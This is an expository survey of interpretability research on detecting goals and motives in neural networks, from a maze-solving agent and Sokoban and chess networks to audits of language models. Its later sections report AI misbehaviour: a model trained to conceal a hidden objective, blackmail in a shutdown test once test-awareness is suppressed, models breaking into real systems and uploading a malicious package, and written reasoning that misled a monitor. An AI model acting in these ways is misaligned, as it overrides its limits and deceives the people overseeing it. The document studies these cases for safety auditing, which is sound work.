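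Even information that the network uses might not be a goal. *High-level interpretability: detecting an AI's objectives* (2023) describes an internal objective as something an agent uses to choose actions by predicting their results. When an agent in a maze chooses actions this way, the position of the cheese could be its objective or only a fact about the maze.

Chalmers's thermostat has the same ambiguity when it reads 60 degrees and is set to 70. Changing the reading to 75 turns the heating off, and so does changing the setting to 55. Someone who changes one of these numbers and sees the heating go off has found a cause, but can't yet tell whether that number is the measured temperature or the desired one.

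### An attempt to isolate the objective

In 2023, one researcher tried to find an agent's objective in its weights without first looking for a circuit. The researcher planned to train a network on one reward until it had learned its environment well, then train it on a different reward in the same environment. This second stage should mainly change the objective, since the network would already have learned the environment. The objective should then show up in θ_B − θ_A, where θ_A is the weights before the second stage and θ_B is the weights after it.

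This didn't work, because the new training could also change how the network chose its moves and how it represented the environment. The researcher then tried reversing the change:

θ* = θ_A − (θ_B − θ_A) = 2θ_A − θ_B

If the weight difference captured the new objective, the network made by subtracting it should avoid the new reward. The researcher briefly retrained this network to repair any general damage from the subtraction, but it showed no tendency to avoid the reward. In retrospect, the researcher saw no reason why reversing a change in the weights should reverse the objective.

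The researcher's account of the mistakes is more useful than the result. The researcher began the experiments without a clear idea of what an objective inside a network would be, and assumed that the network works out its moves from its knowledge and a separate objective. The network might instead contain only habits that different situations trigger. It might also hold a pointer to something in the environment rather than a complete description of the objective. The two rewards were also too closely related. One suggested improvement was to repeat the procedure with many unrelated rewards and average the changes, so that the irrelevant ones cancel out.

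### A mouse trained with cheese in one corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) began with an agent whose behaviour already suggested two goals. Other researchers had trained the agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, to move a mouse through mazes. It receives an image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or keeps it still.

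During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and the network earned a reward when the mouse reached it. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top right therefore earned similar rewards, so training did little to favour one over the other. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes navigated competently towards the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system capably pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

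To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the top-right corner, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the two routes split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

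Straight-line distance is a surprising factor because the mouse can't walk through walls. For an agent that aims efficiently at the cheese, only the number of steps should matter. An effect of straight-line distance looks more like a habit of approaching cheese that appears close. The evidence for this effect is weak, though, because leaving out the distance lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7%.

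### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

They then replaced the values of these 11 channels with their values from another maze. If the channels carry the position of the cheese, the replacement should affect the agent's choice of action only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

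A broader test, covering every open square in 30 mazes, gave weaker support. On average, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. About 70% of the effect remained in the second case, so the channels must carry other information too. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

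In the redirection test, the researchers changed only one of 32,768 activations, setting a chosen position in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured redirection by how strongly the network favoured each step on the shortest path to the chosen square. If p₁ is the probability of the right action at step 1, and so on for t steps, the score is

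P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.324^(1/4) = 0.75. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable, but it also makes control look better than it is. With a score of 0.65 on a ten-step path, the chance of completing the path without a wrong move is about 0.65¹⁰, or 1%.

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with no cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

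### Where control of the mouse failed

The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in channel values from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

Mini and colleagues also tried to weaken or strengthen the pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner separately. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing the maze with a version that had a path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

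Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results suggest that the vector affects where the network registers cheese, like the reading on the thermostat, rather than how strongly it pursues cheese. The corner vector may be closer to the thermostat's setting, since Mini and colleagues suspect that it raises the priority of going to the corner. However, the corner vector worked in only one direction, whereas a setting should work in both.

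The researchers conclude that the network has several goals that depend on the situation, and that it represents them redundantly, in a form that allows partial redirection. The study shows a target that researchers can read and partly move. It doesn't rule out that the network instead has two habits, approaching nearby cheese and heading for the corner, which could produce much the same results.

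### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires thinking several moves ahead. Several studies have examined a type of network called DRC, which keeps a memory between moves and runs its three layers three times before each move. It has no built-in search procedure or separate model of the game, so it must learn any planning during training.

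In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had already computed much of the information needed for the predictions.

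Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded routes matched its later actions more closely. Experiments support the idea that the network acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them comes mainly from individual examples.

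For that experiment, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the correct turn to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits of similar size in random directions.

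| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random directions | Route of a box | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random directions varied widely between runs, but the directions from the probes did better in every layer.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation of the agent's plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that training encourages the agent to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network extra computation before it commits to a course of action.

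A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), replaced the probes with a simpler method, inspecting all 96 of the network's channels, and found that 59 carry the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent or a box will move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

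They also edited activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it would have taken:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Directions from probes for the paths of boxes | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's own path | 53.2% |
| Directions from probes for the agent's own path | 20.7% |

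The scores near 100% show little about planning, because those channels come just before the output. The last two rows show why decoding is not enough. The probe could predict the agent's path, but it relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan, so editing along its direction usually failed.

Because the channels are readable, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds a plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it. When two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Based on this account, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

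Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the path channels work partly like a value function, an internal estimate of how good each action is, because positive values spread from targets and negative ones from obstacles. These values differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for each step, because the channels don't represent the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because the network finishes building it first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

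There is strong evidence that the network plans, since it represents future moves, builds them up by a known process and acts on them. The evidence that it has a goal is less complete, because the edits changed the route or the next action but not where the boxes should end up. A full redirection test would make the agent push boxes to squares that are not targets, using any available route. The researchers attribute the pull towards targets to weights that respond to targets on the board, so there may be no separate goal representation to edit.

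### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can patch the activations for one square at a time.

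The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a slightly altered board and measured the change in the log odds of the right first move, ln(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the first move's destination and the square where the boards differed.

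One attention head carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a random copy of the network.

The information about the later move influences the earlier one, so it is more than a forecast. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good lines, corrupting the squares of one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh. The mechanism depended heavily on the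 type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most where the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved, and much less elsewhere.

However, the network can plan well and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles where some earlier layer chose the right move and the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles and showed the same patterns as in the solved ones. The network's separate output for estimating the chance of winning rated the right move above the chosen one in 97.0% of these puzzles.

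Most of the right moves involved sacrifices, and the network usually chose quieter moves instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe positions, so Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before. The search that supplies the training targets would have put 93.1% of the weight on the right move, so training is not obviously the cause.

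If the network's goal were simply to win, it should play the winning move it has already found. A plan competing with a learned preference for safety fits these cases better. Of the chess experiments, steering against that preference comes closest to changing what the network favours, but it changes one influence on the network's moves, not the outcome it aims for. The experiments support look-ahead and some planning, but not a goal of checkmate.

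### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI with several thousand times as many parameters as the maze network. The model received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It could write out its reasoning before each move, unlike the game-playing networks.

The model's behaviour mostly fitted the goal in its instructions. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in earlier training to associate keys with progress in games. This habit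 would have interfered with its goal, much as the tendency to head for the corner interfered with reaching the cheese.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations just before the model began to reason. Nonlinear probes identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for linear probes in one comparison. The probes' best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in 15 × 15 grids. The walls were much less clear in the reconstructions. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward.

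The decoded grids helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, as if the model had been acting sensibly on an inaccurate map. Some of these moves must match by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

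Decoding recovered only part of the plans. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 42% before reasoning. Predictions of the first five moves were all correct 7.3% of the time at best, using activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contained some information about later moves, but far less than in the Sokoban network.

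The redirection test did not isolate a representation of the goal that the model uses to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues took activations from grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and patched them into the model. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not reliably change the model's moves. Patching had an effect only when it covered all the layers, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the action may simply replace the decision.

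## Finding goals and motives in language models

The maze network had one task, and researchers could see where the mouse went. A language model writes code, gives advice and plays fictional characters, and its goals can change with the prompt. It can also explain its behaviour, but the reasons it gives may not be the actual causes.

Anthropic came across a small example while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. It might have been hiding the discrepancy, or it might have worked out the sum earlier and used its own answer.

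To find out which, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two methods in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first, an attribution graph, showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When writing its reply, the model attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result.

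The second tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a short text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. In this case, the texts referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, not before. That suggests the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote, rather than planning to deceive the user. NLA texts need cautious reading, because the training doesn't require them to be true and they often invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes that recur across several tokens.

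The same procedure can be used for other questions about motive:

1. List the motives that could explain the behaviour, including dull ones such as a habit or a mistake.
2. For each motive, find a prediction that the others don't share, either about the model's activations or about its behaviour on a changed prompt.
3. Test the predictions. Where possible, change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes too.

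### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies this procedure to answers that a model withholds. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They considered three explanations for the drop.

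| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful context changes which option the model represents as correct | The "correct answer" feature is more active on the wrong option | It was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases |
| The model selects the right option, but a later step swaps it | The attention heads that select answers still attend more to the right option | They often attended more to the wrong one |
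| Refusal features interfere with the selection | Suppressing a refusal feature restores accuracy | Accuracy rose to 93% |

The third explanation did best, and the researchers traced how the interference works. Normally, a "need an answer" feature in an attention head's query matches a "correct answer" feature in the key at the right option, so the head attends there and copies that option forward. Under harm pressure, the query also contains a feature the researchers called "refuse and redirect", because in ordinary text it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

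This feature lowers attention to positions where "harm detection" features are active, and the strength of this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. It hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature. The two options then receive similar attention, and the wrong one is often slightly ahead.

The circuit gives little sign that the withholding is strategic, meaning that the model reasons about how to keep the answer from the user. The model represents the right answer, but the researchers found no step in which it picks the wrong one in order to mislead. Its accuracy also suggests that it isn't withholding the answer strategically, because it scores near the 50% expected from random guessing, and a model that always tried to mislead would score close to 0%. However, a model that misled the user on about half the questions would also score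 near 50%.

The circuit is incomplete. Suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic also found that the SAE-like features left out part of the interaction, and presented the work as preliminary. It is still unclear how the model's assessment of harm activates "refuse and redirect", and reasoning about the user could be involved in that step.

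The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The same refusal feature interacts with a feature for medical symptoms, which may help explain why the model tends to send people to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis. Both findings are consistent with a general tendency to redirect people, learned or strengthened in later training.

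### Planning a rhyme

A strategic model would need to represent a later outcome and use it to guide earlier steps. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of this in their attribution graphs. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before starting the second line, the model already represented possible rhymes for its ending, including "rabbit".

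Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to change it. They edited the NLA's text for the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They then converted the original and edited texts back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

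The model represents an outcome several words ahead, and changing that representation can redirect the model. This is similar to the redirection test for the maze network, although the goal lasts for only one line. The edit might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely.

Another experiment avoids that problem. Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for one. When its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA texts for one token of those instructions and used the difference to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

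This is good evidence that the model's choice depended on what it represented as rewarded. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the result isn't evidence of a general drive for reward.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In these cases, nobody knew the model's motive beforehand. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks created a case with a known motive by training a hidden objective into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training.

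Researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

The model also acted on biases that this second stage had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned an objective of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

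Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, so the result does not show that SAE features alone would have been enough.

Later work with AI agents as auditors separated these contributions. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the SAE had mainly been a way to search the training data.

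A repeat of the audit tested an NLA and an SAE trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA could find the objective without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA texts that linked this to known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents.

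The NLA had two advantages, though. It started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held information from the documents about the study. Earlier researchers had also found a feature for reward-model bias in the layer it used. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor with no hint might have chosen that layer. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of these behaviours that they found.

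Access to more data could make the search harder. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything, because the agents with full access spent most of their time on second-stage data.

### Auditing 56 models

One model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained in each behaviour using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

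An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with openings written by another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
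| Forcing the first words of a reply, with openings written by another model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that use activations helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models trained on conversations, and SAEs gave little benefit with any type of model.

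These figures reflect both how much information the tools contained and how well this agent used them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to guess correctly from good evidence. A better auditor might learn more from the same tools.

In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of unexpected behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Agents had to predict how changing the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. The test is demanding but fair, because an explanation that identifies the real cause should help with such predictions.

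### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations that takes less compute. The lens lists words that a model is disposed to output, now or later.

The lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token would change the final stream at that token and every later one. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

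J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging is meant to remove effects that are peculiar to one prompt. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final steps directly to the activation and works less well in earlier layers.

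The words from the lens can reveal something that is not yet in the model's output. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

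The researchers also tried the lens on the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" were consistently among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a similar model without the objective, and the logit lens did not show them. This makes the lens promising for screening, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know them would have to notice them among many ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

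A word in the lens doesn't show what role the concept plays. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about cheating on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where it could cheat. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests. But many of these words had already appeared after training on the documents alone, so they may partly reflect what the model had read rather than an intention to deceive.

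The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, which leaves Chalmers's problem of telling "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. A well-practised behaviour might not involve these directions, since the model can do many routine tasks without them.

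Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because a few token positions have very erratic gradients but count as much as the rest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a separate matrix for each group, and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. Their version, the J++ lens, was more reliable at finding the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

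### Good behaviour and awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has good values or because it has noticed that it is being tested. If good values are the reason, it should behave the same way when it believes the situation is real.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's representations of being tested. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%.

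The Jacobian lens allowed a more specific version of the experiment. In the test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction.

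| | Normal | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model therefore behaved well partly because it was aware of the test. In 93% of the altered runs, it still did not attempt blackmail, and it usually gave ethical reasons. Test awareness and ethical concerns both seem to have influenced its behaviour, and an ordinary test could not have separated them.

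Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not enough to detect test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for it in Claude Opus 4.6 across 16 evaluations. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The detected rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, as it should. However, the method can't give the true rate of awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it.

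### Personas and emergent misalignment

A model's behaviour may also change because it is playing a different character. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played characters other than Claude, the Jacobian lens often showed "fictional" or "disclaimer" at the start of the model's turn. These words did not rank highly when the model answered as itself.

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training, and found several features that seemed to represent personas. The most important was active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave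 better.

These experiments suggest that the narrow training strengthened a persona the model could already imitate, which would explain why the effects spread to so many topics. But a persona is not a goal in the stronger sense, because the feature doesn't identify an outcome the model is trying to bring about.

### Motives in real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to find a secret in a fictional company's system. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

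In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first report, in July, largely accepted this explanation, but the company later decided it had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

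For the second investigation, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, better evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but carried on in about 45% either way |
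| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Continued in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | Continued in 23% of runs, nearly always only reading data |
| Internal research model | An invented company name in place of the real one | Stopped in none of the runs instead of 5.5% |

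Mythos 5's behaviour does not fit an honest mistake well. When separate copies of the model saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly did so for only about 1%. Complete indifference does not fit well either, since an unambiguous statement did stop the upload. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

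Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Signs that it lacked permission therefore had much more effect than signs that the target was real.

The internal evidence was weaker. Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, NLA texts indicated that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing to suggest doubt. A second tool compared activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest unspoken doubts, but NLA texts can contain false claims, and the difference found by the second tool is small.

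NLA texts also described some of the model's answers to later questions as "building a justification for continuing". This could be a sign of a motive, or just a description of the answer, which did argue for continuing. Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more. A full circuit would have been more informative but hardly practical. Anthropic says tracing one takes hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

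Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The early version of Opus 4.6 involved in one incident tried repeatedly to abandon its exercise, but the command to quit did not work. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. This behaviour supports Anthropic's finding, because a model with a separate reason to break into systems would have been less likely to quit.

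The published internal analyses mostly tested whether the models believed what they wrote, rather than searching for other goals. The conclusion about goals therefore rests mainly on the models' actions and written reasoning. Written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently.

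## What changes as models get larger

Anthropic could barely trace circuits through runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. The difficulty was the length of the behaviour, which can grow without the model getting larger. A larger model has more parts to search and needs more computation for each run. People also have more to read, and more of the model's behaviour may go unexplained. These problems grow at different rates, so a method can cope with one and still fail because of another.

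### A worked estimate

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, in 12 layers of 12 heads. Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, has 70 billion, in 80 layers of 64 heads. With L layers and H heads in each, the number of edges, counted as before, is

Σ [(3H + 1)(1 + (H + 1)l) + H] + 1 + L(H + 1)

where the sum runs from l = 0 to l = L − 1. For a prompt of fixed length, the computation in one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

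| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | 600 times |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 5,200 | 33 times |
| Edges | 32,491 | 39,667,961 | 1,200 times |
| Computation to estimate every edge with EAP | 1 unit | 600 units | 600 times |
| Computation to patch every edge separately | 1 unit | 730,000 units | 730,000 times |

If patching every edge took an hour on GPT-2 small, it would take more than 80 years on Chinchilla with the same hardware. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient method, needs three passes whatever the model's size, so a search that took one second on GPT-2 small would take ten minutes on Chinchilla. Gradient methods make the search practical on large models, though these models also need far more memory.

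Reading the resulting circuit is harder to speed up. If a circuit keeps 1% of a model's edges and a person spends one minute on each of those edges, reading the circuit in GPT-2 small would take about five and a half hours, and reading the one in Chinchilla would take more than three years of full-time work. Circuits in larger models need not keep the same share of edges, so this estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained person reading an attribution graph could often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

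Those times are for short prompts. Anthropic says that analysing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning will take better methods and perhaps AI help to interpret the results. A text of 5,000 tokens has 100 times as many positions as a text of 50, but about 10,000 times as many pairs of positions between which attention could move information.

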